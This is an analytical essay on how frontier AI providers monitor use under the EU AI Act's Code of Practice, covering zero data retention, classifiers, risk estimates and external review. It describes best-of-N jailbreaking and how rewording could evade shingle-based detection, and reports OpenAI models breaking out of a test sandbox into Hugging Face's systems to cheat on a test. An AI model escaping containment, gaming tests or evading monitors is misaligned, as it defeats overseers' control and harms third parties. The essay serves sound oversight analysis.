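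Identity checks also raise privacy concerns. Anthropic's revised policy, in force since July 2026, allows it to ask users of its consumer plans for government ID and biometric data, but Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* notes that the policy does not explain when Anthropic will ask for them. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worry about what will happen to their data. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that the company uses the data only to confirm identity and does not train models on them. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, such as to review an appeal.

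These promises restrict how the companies use the data, but the data still exist. OpenAI uses Persona as well, so one breach there could expose clients of both companies. A provider can reduce the damage by asking for ID only from people who want the riskier capabilities. It would be reduced further if institutions vouched for their members. A university already knows who its researchers are, so the provider would need only its confirmation.

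## Monitoring use when client data are confidential

After an identity check, a provider knows who holds an account, but not what that person does with the model. It could find out by reading the prompts and the model's answers, but in a bank's customer-service assistant these contain customers' names, balances and complaints, which the bank must keep confidential. Many large clients therefore ask for zero data retention, an agreement under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers.

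### What the provider can see on each route

A provider usually sees most in its own consumer apps, where it stores conversations so that users can return to them. If a user of Claude deletes a chat, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

Anthropic normally deletes API clients' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* If its classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse.

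Under zero data retention, the provider loses most of the text but keeps some information. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and its *API and data retention* says it may also keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Providers also have account, billing and usage data, from which they can tell that a client is using far more tokens than their tests allowed for, but not whether the client is processing invoices or breaking into a network.

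The most powerful integrations can leave Anthropic with the fewest records of how Claude is used. If a client has a zero data retention agreement, Anthropic may still keep data for up to 30 days when Claude runs code on Anthropic's machines, but the agreement applies in full when the client connects Claude to a command line on its own machines.

OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a client for a specific model if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It then keeps the content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. But OpenAI notifies the client in writing before the withdrawal, which also warns a client that is misusing the model.

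Clients that want OpenAI to store their data in Europe must accept zero data retention or one of three other arrangements that limit what OpenAI stores or what its staff can read. OpenAI may therefore know less about these clients than about those on its standard terms, although the EU's rules are meant to protect the European market.

On a reseller's cloud, which client data are kept and who can see them depend on both the cloud and the model. Amazon Bedrock does not share clients' content with the models' developers, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS itself keeps all Claude Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review it. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

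OpenAI can't see the prompts sent to its models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft looks for abuse itself, and its employees may read samples of suspicious traffic. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees work there. But when clients use Claude on the same cloud, Anthropic processes the data.

Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes several sets of rules. For ordinary Gemini models, Google may keep logs of suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, but by default it exempts clients with a negotiated master agreement, who probably include many of its largest clients. For Claude Fable and OpenAI's newest models, it keeps logs of everything for up to 30 days unless the model's developer has approved an exemption. Google's documentation requires clients using Fable 5 to share these data with Anthropic, but according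 to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the data stay in Google's cloud.

| Route | Who holds the prompts and answers | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's consumer app | The developer, normally until the user deletes them | Stored conversations |
| Developer's API, standard terms | The developer, for up to 30 days, or longer if flagged | Text during that period |
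| Developer's API, zero data retention | The client | Usage data and classifier results; flagged text in some cases |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | No text |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft, if it selects them for human review | No text |
| Claude on Microsoft's cloud | Anthropic | Much the same as on its own API |
| Claude Fable on Google's cloud | Google, for up to 30 days | Unclear, because the companies' documents conflict |
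| Published weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nothing |

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, found little evidence that anyone tracks how people use open models.

### How clients won back zero data retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made 30-day data retention a condition of use on every access route. Anthropic explained that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect that the successful version followed hundreds of similar attempts.

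The retention condition caused particular trouble on Amazon Bedrock, where clients at first had to let their data go from AWS to Anthropic. The promise that data would stay inside AWS had helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and security reviews (InfoQ, 2026). Some businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, did not run its verified tests because retention, which was meant to make the model safer, would have exposed the questions. The public therefore did not get the foundation's independent measurement of the model.

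On 19 August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system it says can find patterns of misuse without giving its staff access to clients' text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's rule requiring data logs. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and offered eligible clients zero data retention on Fable until the system was ready.

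The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Thirty-day retention remains the standard, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the temporary exemption for Fable but not for Mythos. On Bedrock, the exemption is due to end on 31 December 2026. Within three months, commercial pressure had changed what a provider could see of the use of its most capable generally available model, although the model's abilities gave the provider the same reason to monitor it as before.

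### What the law and the Code allow

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. A bank is the controller of its customers' data, and the company that runs the model for the bank is normally a processor. If the bank uses Claude, that company is Anthropic when access is through Anthropic's own API and Amazon when it is through Bedrock.

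Suppose a bank customer writes to the assistant about a disputed payment, and the bank collects the message to resolve the dispute. If the provider decides to use the message to study how people misuse the model, it is pursuing its own purpose and becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that the customer's interests and rights do not override. It may still collect only what it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. If a classifier's score is enough, the provider can hardly justify keeping the message.

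The GDPR therefore allows monitoring but favours methods that reveal little. It doesn't apply to totals that nobody can trace back to a person. Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider a stronger reason to monitor, since it requires an assessment of the risks from use, but it doesn't mention reading clients' messages.

EU law also protects trade secrets, but only if their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A drug company that let a supplier read unpublished formulas without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its claim to protection. Lawyers and doctors have duties of professional secrecy, which vary between countries. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, clients said that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material and that any human reviewer had to be one of their own people, which rules out review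 by the provider's staff.

Contracts add limits that the law doesn't impose, but they can also remove those limits. For example, Anthropic may anonymise a business client's data for research or statistics if the contract permits it. A provider that wants to know how companies use its model can therefore negotiate for the right to anonymise their data for these purposes.

Two of the Code's recitals, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, address confidentiality. Recital (d) preserves duties of confidentiality "to the extent required by Union law" and commits the AI Office to protecting what providers send it. Recital (e) provides for "proportionate protection" of sensitive details in agreements to share information about systemic risk. Data protection and trade secrets clearly fall under recital (d). A provider's promise of zero retention to win a client is a weaker excuse for not monitoring,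 because EU law does not generally require such a promise.

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring after release and lists eleven example methods. Most of them don't need client data:

- collecting feedback from end users
- offering reporting channels, which can be anonymous
- providing forms for incident reports
- paying people who find flaws
- setting up community tests and public leaderboards
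- talking to people whom the model affects
- watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media
- supporting outside research

The other three are privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata, collecting information about breaches of the model's terms of use, and monitoring things that outsiders can't see, such as a hidden chain of thought. The first and third need access to the model's traffic, or at least to signals derived from it. If clients run the model on another company's cloud, the provider would have to get those signals from that company.

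### Learning from use without reading it freely

Classifiers can check each request while the model is answering it and store only a result, such as "malware, high severity". This works under zero data retention and can stop an answer immediately. It misses attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests and dangers the classifier's developers did not anticipate. Accuracy figures are scarce. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the classifier it trained after Amazon's bypass covers only one known technique, not all misuse in ordinary traffic. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" when a client has opted out of human review, but does not say by how much.

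Software can also compare requests without keeping readable copies. For its most permissive hacking model, Google may create "anonymized shingles" from clients' prompts and responses. Shingling normally cuts a text into short, overlapping runs of words and converts each run into a code. Two prompts that share most of their codes are nearly identical, so the method could reveal the hundreds of near-copies that best-of-N jailbreaking produces. It would work less well against someone who used another AI model to reword each prompt completely.

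Aggregated summaries show what most clients use the model for. Anthropic's Clio, which Pratt and Tanjaya cite as an early example of reporting on use, has a model summarise conversations and group them by topic. Analysts see descriptions of the larger groups rather than individual conversations. A provider could use this to find out, for example, that many banks now let their assistants send email, and add email to its next tests. Summaries are almost useless for catching criminals because they leave out small groups to protect privacy.

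Differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics, has the same limit. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution, the standard deviation of a count is √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives each client stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, which hardly matters in a count of 40,000 clients who use a command line but would hide a group of five.

Tool descriptions could be especially useful for the provider's risk scenarios. A client that connects a model to a payment system normally sends a description of the payment command with each request. According to its documentation, Anthropic stores such descriptions for up to 24 hours for one feature, even under zero data retention. If contracts allowed it, a provider could use software to sort the descriptions into types, such as "email" or "payments", and keep only the totals. Without reading any conversations,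 it would then know which affordances clients give its model, though not whether anyone has to approve the payments.

When the client runs the filters and reviews, the sensitive text stays in storage that the client controls. In Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, clients can keep the logs in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They send the alerts to the client, whose staff investigate. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, except that OpenAI also receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the client.

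This difference matters when the client is the attacker. A bank has good reason to follow up an alert about a stolen password, but a front company won't want to act on an alert about its own attack. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to such a client. Neither company said in its announcement whether the new systems can connect activity across separate clients, which would be necessary to catch a criminal group with ten companies. Neither gave figures for missed attacks or false alarms.

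With secure hardware, clients don't have to rely only on a promise that nobody will read their data. In confidential computing, the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that even the operator of the machine can't read it. Before sending data, the client asks for proof of which program is running, a check known as remote attestation. The chip computes a code from the program and signs it, and the client compares this code with that of a version it trusts. If the two match, the client releases the key to its data. The safety program can then read the text inside the protected memory and let out only an alert.

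The hardware protects the text but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. An alert with ten possible categories and five levels of severity carries less than six bits of information, which protects the client but gives an investigator very little to work with. Clients also have to approve every new version of the classifier because each has a different code, but the provider may need to replace a classifier within days of discovering a bypass. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems.

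### Why a good detector still raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious attacks. Its detector flags 95% of those accounts and 0.1% of the others. This produces 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts belong to people planning attacks.

At ten minutes per account, staff would need about 1,700 hours to review them all. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 100,000. Fable 5's classifiers at launch triggered in up to 5% of sessions. If 5% of accounts here led to an investigation, there would be 500,000 investigations. Many false alarms are acceptable when the only consequence is an answer from a weaker model, but not when the system accuses clients.

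A second check makes the number of flagged accounts manageable. Suppose software examines each flagged account's history and passes on to staff 90% of the real attackers and 2% of the false alarms. That leaves about 86 attackers and 200 innocent accounts, which staff could review in about 48 hours. But under ordinary zero data retention, the software has no history to examine unless the client has kept it and lets the software analyse it.

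Suppose the provider can't monitor 40% of its accounts, and 100 attackers are spread evenly across all accounts. Sixty of them are in the monitored part, and the detector catches 57. If half of those 60 then move to unmonitored accounts, the detector catches only about 29, so the provider misses about 71% of the attackers even though it still monitors 60% of accounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic approve clients individually for zero data retention, so attackers can't switch to it on their own, but they could steal an approved client's credentials. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it found involved stolen business credentials, and says such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. Attackers could also switch to a cloud whose operator reviews less, or run downloaded weights. A provider that extrapolates from its monitored accounts to unmonitored ones will therefore probably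 underestimate misuse.

### What clients can report instead

Clients know much of what the provider can't see, including who their users are and what happened after the model answered. Under Measure 9.1, signatories must make it easier for downstream companies, users and others to report serious incidents to the provider or the authorities. The provider must then send its own first report to the AI Office by the deadlines in Measure 9.3. These are two days for disrupted critical infrastructure and generally five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as serious damage to someone's health.

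The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. Suppose an attacker uses a model to enter a hospital's network on 1 April. The hospital discovers the intrusion on 20 May, and its software supplier traces it to the model on 10 June and tells the provider the same day. The provider can meet its five-day deadline by reporting on 15 June, but unless it flagged the activity in April, its 30-day logs expired at the beginning of May. Recital (j) of the Code warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a provider hears of it, so providers must keep track of relevant information beforehand.

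Contracts could close part of the gap. A provider could require clients with zero data retention to keep their own logs for six months, report a suspected incident within three days, and hand over the relevant part of those logs after a serious incident. It could also ask them once a year which tools their products use and roughly how many people they serve. Cloud companies already make some demands of this kind. AWS may ask a client about its use of Bedrock after a suspected violation and suspend the client if it doesn't reply. OpenAI makes clients with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, but those clients may lack the skill to recognise an attack.

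Anthropic's API also has user profiles, which let clients supply information about their own customers without including any prompts. The provider could learn from them whether an assistant serves hospitals or hobbyists. But the profiles can contain personal data, so a client needs a good reason to send them.

Clients are more likely to cooperate if they get something useful back. Under Article 53 they already receive documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, and the Code's separate transparency chapter generally gives signatories 14 days to answer a downstream company's request for further information. A provider could add warnings about new attacks, advice on which permissions to restrict and alerts about stolen credentials. Pratt and Tanjaya observe that the lack of agreed responsibilities often leads to "finger-pointing". Companies that build applications hold much of the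 data but may be unable to share them because of privacy rules or competition, while model providers are better placed to combine information from many sources.

The industry submission on the Code's second draft proposed that providers investigate only the reports they receive. There is a reasonable case for this. A report comes from someone who has seen a problem, so it usually contains more context than a classifier's alert. The provider also doesn't have to search millions of innocent conversations, and the client decides what to disclose.

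Attackers don't report themselves, and their victims often can't tell which model they used. Suppose someone recognises a model's involvement in one incident out of ten and reports half of those. Each incident then has a 5% chance of reaching the provider. Even 58 incidents would have about a 5% chance of producing no reports, so a provider that has received none can't rule out dozens of incidents. Reports also arrive too late to prevent the harm, and when an attack runs through several clients, each sees only its own part.

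Relying on a client's reports is more defensible when the client is honest and can observe the harm. A bank will probably notice if its assistant gives customers wrong balances, and a recruitment firm can test whether its product disadvantages older applicants. For cyberattacks and weapons, where the user may be the source of the risk, a provider also needs some automated monitoring that the client can't switch off.

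## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable with incomplete knowledge of use

Even after testing its model, a provider doesn't know how many criminals use it through a reseller, or what clients under zero data retention have built with it. It must still decide, because a signatory of the Code may release a model, or keep it on the market, only if it judges the systemic risk acceptable. The Code sets no numerical limit. Each provider writes its own criteria, explains them in its Framework and defends the result to the AI Office.

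### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Risk tiers mainly describe what a model can do. Suppose the provider of the imaginary model Larch has three tiers for cyber offence: the model can explain known attacks, break into a weakly defended company network, or break into a well-defended one. Larch reaches the middle tier, but that alone doesn't settle whether the provider may release it. Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's Code also requires the provider to justify how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk.

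The Framework must also describe in advance which safeguards the provider will need at each tier. The provider can take the deployment context into account when choosing these safeguards, for example by offering a middle-tier model only on routes where someone checks the clients and closes accounts after repeated attacks.

Providers can change their criteria later if they record how and why. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report came with new thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz observes that the biological threshold now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, and worries about the other paths to a weapon that this leaves out. Mowshowitz also expects companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A threshold rewritten just before a release no longer works as a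 commitment.

The safety margin must allow for weak tests, safeguards that people get around, and changes in the model after the assessment. The Code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a provider whose earlier assessments proved too optimistic needs a wider margin.

Anthropic has had to make such a correction. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the company had no biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Its February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". It thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it now considers it more likely that there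 are similar problems it doesn't know about. A margin that only allows for errors on known routes would not cover a source of risk that the assessment missed.

### An estimate for two routes

The Code lets providers add risk estimates to their capability tiers, and these estimates can show which deployment route matters most. The simplest estimate multiplies three numbers for each route: the number of malicious users, the chance that each gets useful help from the model, and the chance that someone with such help then causes harm.

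Suppose that, over a year, 20 malicious users reach Larch through the provider's verified and monitored API, and five through a reseller that doesn't monitor its clients. Each user has a 1.5% chance of getting useful help through the API and a 63% chance through the reseller, as in the earlier example of repeated attempts with and without account closures. Useful help leads to harm in one case in ten. All these numbers are invented.

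| Route | Malicious users | Chance of useful help | Chance of harm after help | Expected harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, monitored API | 20 | 1.5% | 10% | 0.030 |
| Unmonitored reseller | 5 | 63% | 10% | 0.315 |
| Total | 25 | | | 0.345 |

The reseller accounts for a fifth of the malicious users but 91% of the expected harm. If the users act independently, the chance of at least one harmful event in the year is about 30%.

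The provider can't observe most of these inputs, so it should find out which ones could change the decision. It knows least about the number of malicious users at the reseller. If there is one malicious user there instead of five, the reseller still accounts for 68% of the expected harm, and if there are 20, it accounts for 98%. It would take 210 malicious users on the API to match the reseller's expected harm of 0.315. The provider can therefore be fairly sure that the reseller is the more dangerous route without knowing exactly how many malicious users it has.

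Changing the 10% chance of harm, by contrast, changes the total but not the reseller's 91% share. If the chance is really 1%, the total falls to 0.0345, and if it is 30%, the total rises to 1.035. Whether the risk is acceptable can therefore depend on this estimate, but which route the provider should deal with first does not. The share would change only if the users on the two routes differed in skill. If those at the reseller were novices with a 2% chance of causing harm, they would account for 68% of the total.

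The API's low figure depends on the identity check. If five of the 20 API users can buy enough verified accounts to keep trying, their chance of useful help also rises to 63%. These five users would then add about as much expected harm as the five at the reseller, nearly doubling the total to about 0.65. A provider that relies on such an estimate should test its identity check before it spends more on improving the reseller's.

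### Closing the route, limiting it or adding safeguards

The provider could stop supplying the reseller. It could limit the route to clients whose identity and business the reseller has checked, which might reduce the malicious users there from five to one. It could also make the reseller's filter ten times harder to get past, or have the reseller flag attacks and close accounts as the API does.

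| Choice | Expected harm, reseller | Expected harm, both routes | Both routes, times three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.315 | 0.345 | 1.035 |
| Close the route | 0 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| Admit only checked clients | 0.063 | 0.093 | 0.279 |
| Ten times stronger filter at the reseller | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.233 |
| Flag attacks and close accounts | 0.0075 | 0.0375 | 0.1125 |
| Check clients and close accounts | 0.0015 | 0.0315 | 0.0945 |

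The stronger filter fails once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 1,000, but someone who can try 1,000 times still has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once. At the reseller, closing accounts and keeping the ordinary filter leaves less than a sixth as much expected harm as using the stronger filter, because closing accounts prevents most attempts.

Suppose the provider accepts at most 0.1 expected harmful events per year and multiplies its estimate by three as a safety margin. Closing the route meets this limit, as does combining client checks with account closures, but account closures alone narrowly exceed it. The difference between 0.0945 and 0.1125 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, so the provider shouldn't treat the result as precise. The estimate is more useful for comparing the choices than for establishing the total.

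Closing the route looks best only if the attackers give up. If all five move to the API, the expected harm is 0.0375, the same as if the reseller had closed accounts. If they instead download another company's model that has a 30% chance of helping them, they add 0.15 expected harmful events that do not appear in Larch's assessment. Closing the route would also cut off every honest client of the reseller. In this example, combining checks and closures achieves nearly the same reduction and keeps the honest clients, provided the reseller agrees and lets the provider verify that the combination works.

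The calculation counts every harmful event equally. If a provider expects attackers who use the model through the reseller to target hospitals and those who use the API to target online shops, it should also weight the events by damage.

### Stating the assumptions and when they fail

If the provider uses such an estimate, it has to disclose what the estimate depends on. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to explain uncertainties and assumptions about use and integration, and Measure 7.2 requires it to state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The provider should pair each important assumption with a condition that shows when it has failed.

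Some possible entries for Larch are:

| Assumption | Condition that ends the justification | How the provider would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The reseller closes an account at the third flag | The reseller stops doing this or allows more flags | Monthly totals that the contract requires |
| A verified account costs an attacker about $100 | The resale price falls below $20 | Checks of criminal marketplaces |
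| No client's agent uses more than 100 million tokens on one task | Clients regularly exceed that amount | Billing data |
| Bank staff approve every payment an assistant prepares | A large client removes the approval step | A yearly questionnaire and a duty to report changes |

"More than five malicious users at the reseller" would also be a true condition, but the provider would never know when it was met. None of the conditions in the table requires the provider to read a client's conversations.

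The Model Report must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full ability. If all 25 malicious users got useful help, the expected number of harmful events would be 2.5. With client checks and account closures, the provider estimates 0.0315, about an eightieth as many. The case for releasing Larch therefore depends almost entirely on its safeguards, and the AI Office should ask for the evidence on them first.

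### Changes that require an updated report

Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the failure conditions in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
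- Its use or its integrations into AI systems have changed materially or will do so.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- Developments have made earlier tests less valid for real use, materially improved testing methods or shown in some other way that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The provider must assess its own changes to the model before releasing them. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time after learning of a problem to update its report. It must give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, it may allow a delay of up to 15 business days, but the provider must first send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding.

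A provider of one of the most capable models may skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, even if ten times as many hospitals now depend on it. The example about changed use still applies, but only if the provider notices the change, which a fixed date would prompt it to look for.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are safety frameworks that predate the Code.

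On integration, OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for a new assessment if a significant change in deployment, such as opening a model to fine-tuning or releasing its weights, meant the old one no longer applied. Under its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models with scaffolding and other additions so that the results would also cover systems people were likely to build. Google DeepMind's approach is closer to the Code's "reasonably foreseeable" standard because it covers what others might do, while OpenAI's rule is based on the company's own changes.

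In its August report, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from a misaligned model (one that acts against its developer's intentions) is less likely to come from use outside the company than from use inside it. It rates most such harm from internal use as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from external use as only "somewhat likely" to be. This lower confidence about external use is reasonable because Anthropic can monitor its own staff's agents more closely than a client's.

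OpenAI's framework called for tests at the model's highest settings, which covers a client who chooses the longest reasoning but doesn't by itself cover an attacker who makes a thousand cheap attempts. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of tests found that all three companies used extra compute or repeated attempts for some risks. An assessor would also need to know the largest budget they used and what it cost.

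The companies differ most in how they handle use they can't monitor. OpenAI's framework listed monitoring and trust-based access among its possible safeguards, and the company can withdraw zero data retention from a client for a particular model. Anthropic made data retention a condition of using its strongest models, then exempted some clients. Google normally exempts clients with a negotiated master agreement from its logging of ordinary Gemini models. An estimate for Google's cloud should therefore treat these clients as a separate route with its own probability of useful help.

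The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's August report has no chapter, rating or threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own, but finds the omission odd. OpenAI and Google DeepMind include them in their frameworks. Anthropic does test its models for hacking, and as a signatory of the Code it has to assess cyber offence in its Model Reports. But readers can't learn from the public risk report whether Anthropic considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable.

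The Code is also stricter than a framework a company writes for itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A signatory of the Code doesn't have that flexibility and may not proceed unless it can show that the risk is acceptable.

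### METR's review of Anthropic's report

On 20 October 2026, METR, the non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete, reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report that covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model could cause catastrophic harm without any malicious user. Anthropic had rated this risk as low for its models as of mid-July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the rating was right.

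They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training to make the models behave as intended. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

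Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

If a risk is rated low mainly because a model lacks capability, the rating may not hold for the next model. Anthropic's argument starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as planning without writing the plan down. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. AISI's finding in December that newer models can solve harder problems without written reasoning is therefore directly relevant to the rating. Anthropic could make such progress a failure condition, for example by specifying the hardest kind of problem a model may solve without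 written reasoning before the company must repeat its assessment.

In May, METR (2026) had also agreed with Anthropic's earlier conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but had judged the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. Among other things, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

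In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models of 15 July. But METR found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. None of the three reviews gave much reason to object to Anthropic's final ratings. However, the Code requires a detailed justification as well as a correct conclusion, because the provider will use the same reasoning for its next model.

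### The AI Office's first requests

Unlike METR, the AI Office can compel answers. It sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready and either to have signed the Code or to have found another way to comply with the Act. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

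The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers. The last of these could help fill the largest gaps in a provider's knowledge. For example, a software firm that has connected a model to hospital equipment can tell the Office about problems that the model's provider hasn't asked about or doesn't want to hear about.

The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In their statement on the European Commission's Code, the chairs of its drafting group had called for 100 staff in the unit for AI safety alone and 200 for implementing the whole Act, along with higher pay and faster hiring. Under the Code, 20 business days is an appropriate time to test a model for most systemic risks, so a unit of 36 can test only a few models itself and has to rely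 mostly on what providers report.

The size of the fines is less of a problem than detecting wrong assessments, which the Office has to do before it can impose a fine. For a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A case in July 2026, just before the Office received its powers, tested this. Two OpenAI models, including the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. They used a flaw in another company's software that the company did not yet know about, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on the test.

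Benifei, a politician closely involved with the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from OpenAI's blog post. The AI Office may have received a confidential report, but Benifei had not seen the reporting system work. Article 55 had required providers to report serious incidents since August 2025, although the Commission could not yet fine them for not reporting.

No client took part in the intrusion, so neither identity checks nor monitoring of client traffic could have prevented it. The estimate for Larch has no row for this route. A Model Report must cover the route, because Measure 7.1 requires a description of the provider's own use of the model, including to develop and evaluate other models. A provider should therefore add its own test environments to its list of routes and assess what a model could reach from each.

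The case also shows why the Code includes incidents with "a similar model" among the grounds for an update. Anthropic found three of its four cases of unauthorised access only when it searched about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the fourth in August, in records that the first search had missed, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find any of them if it had waited for an incident with its own model to become public.

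### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not others followed.

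Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had started working with nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. They also received company hardware and a workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This goes further than the October review, which Anthropic could have blocked.

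Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so Gyges is right that the comparison with banks fails on this point, and an evaluator without legal powers shouldn't be the only check. But the arrangement has already produced more than approval, since METR's reviews contain criticism that Anthropic would have had commercial reasons to avoid.

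Redaction is a more immediate weakness. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement.

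Cotra (2026) thinks, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that producing and publishing evidence should take priority over verifying companies' claims. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion and writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies' claims are also too imprecise to confirm or refute. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can check the evaluators as well as the company.

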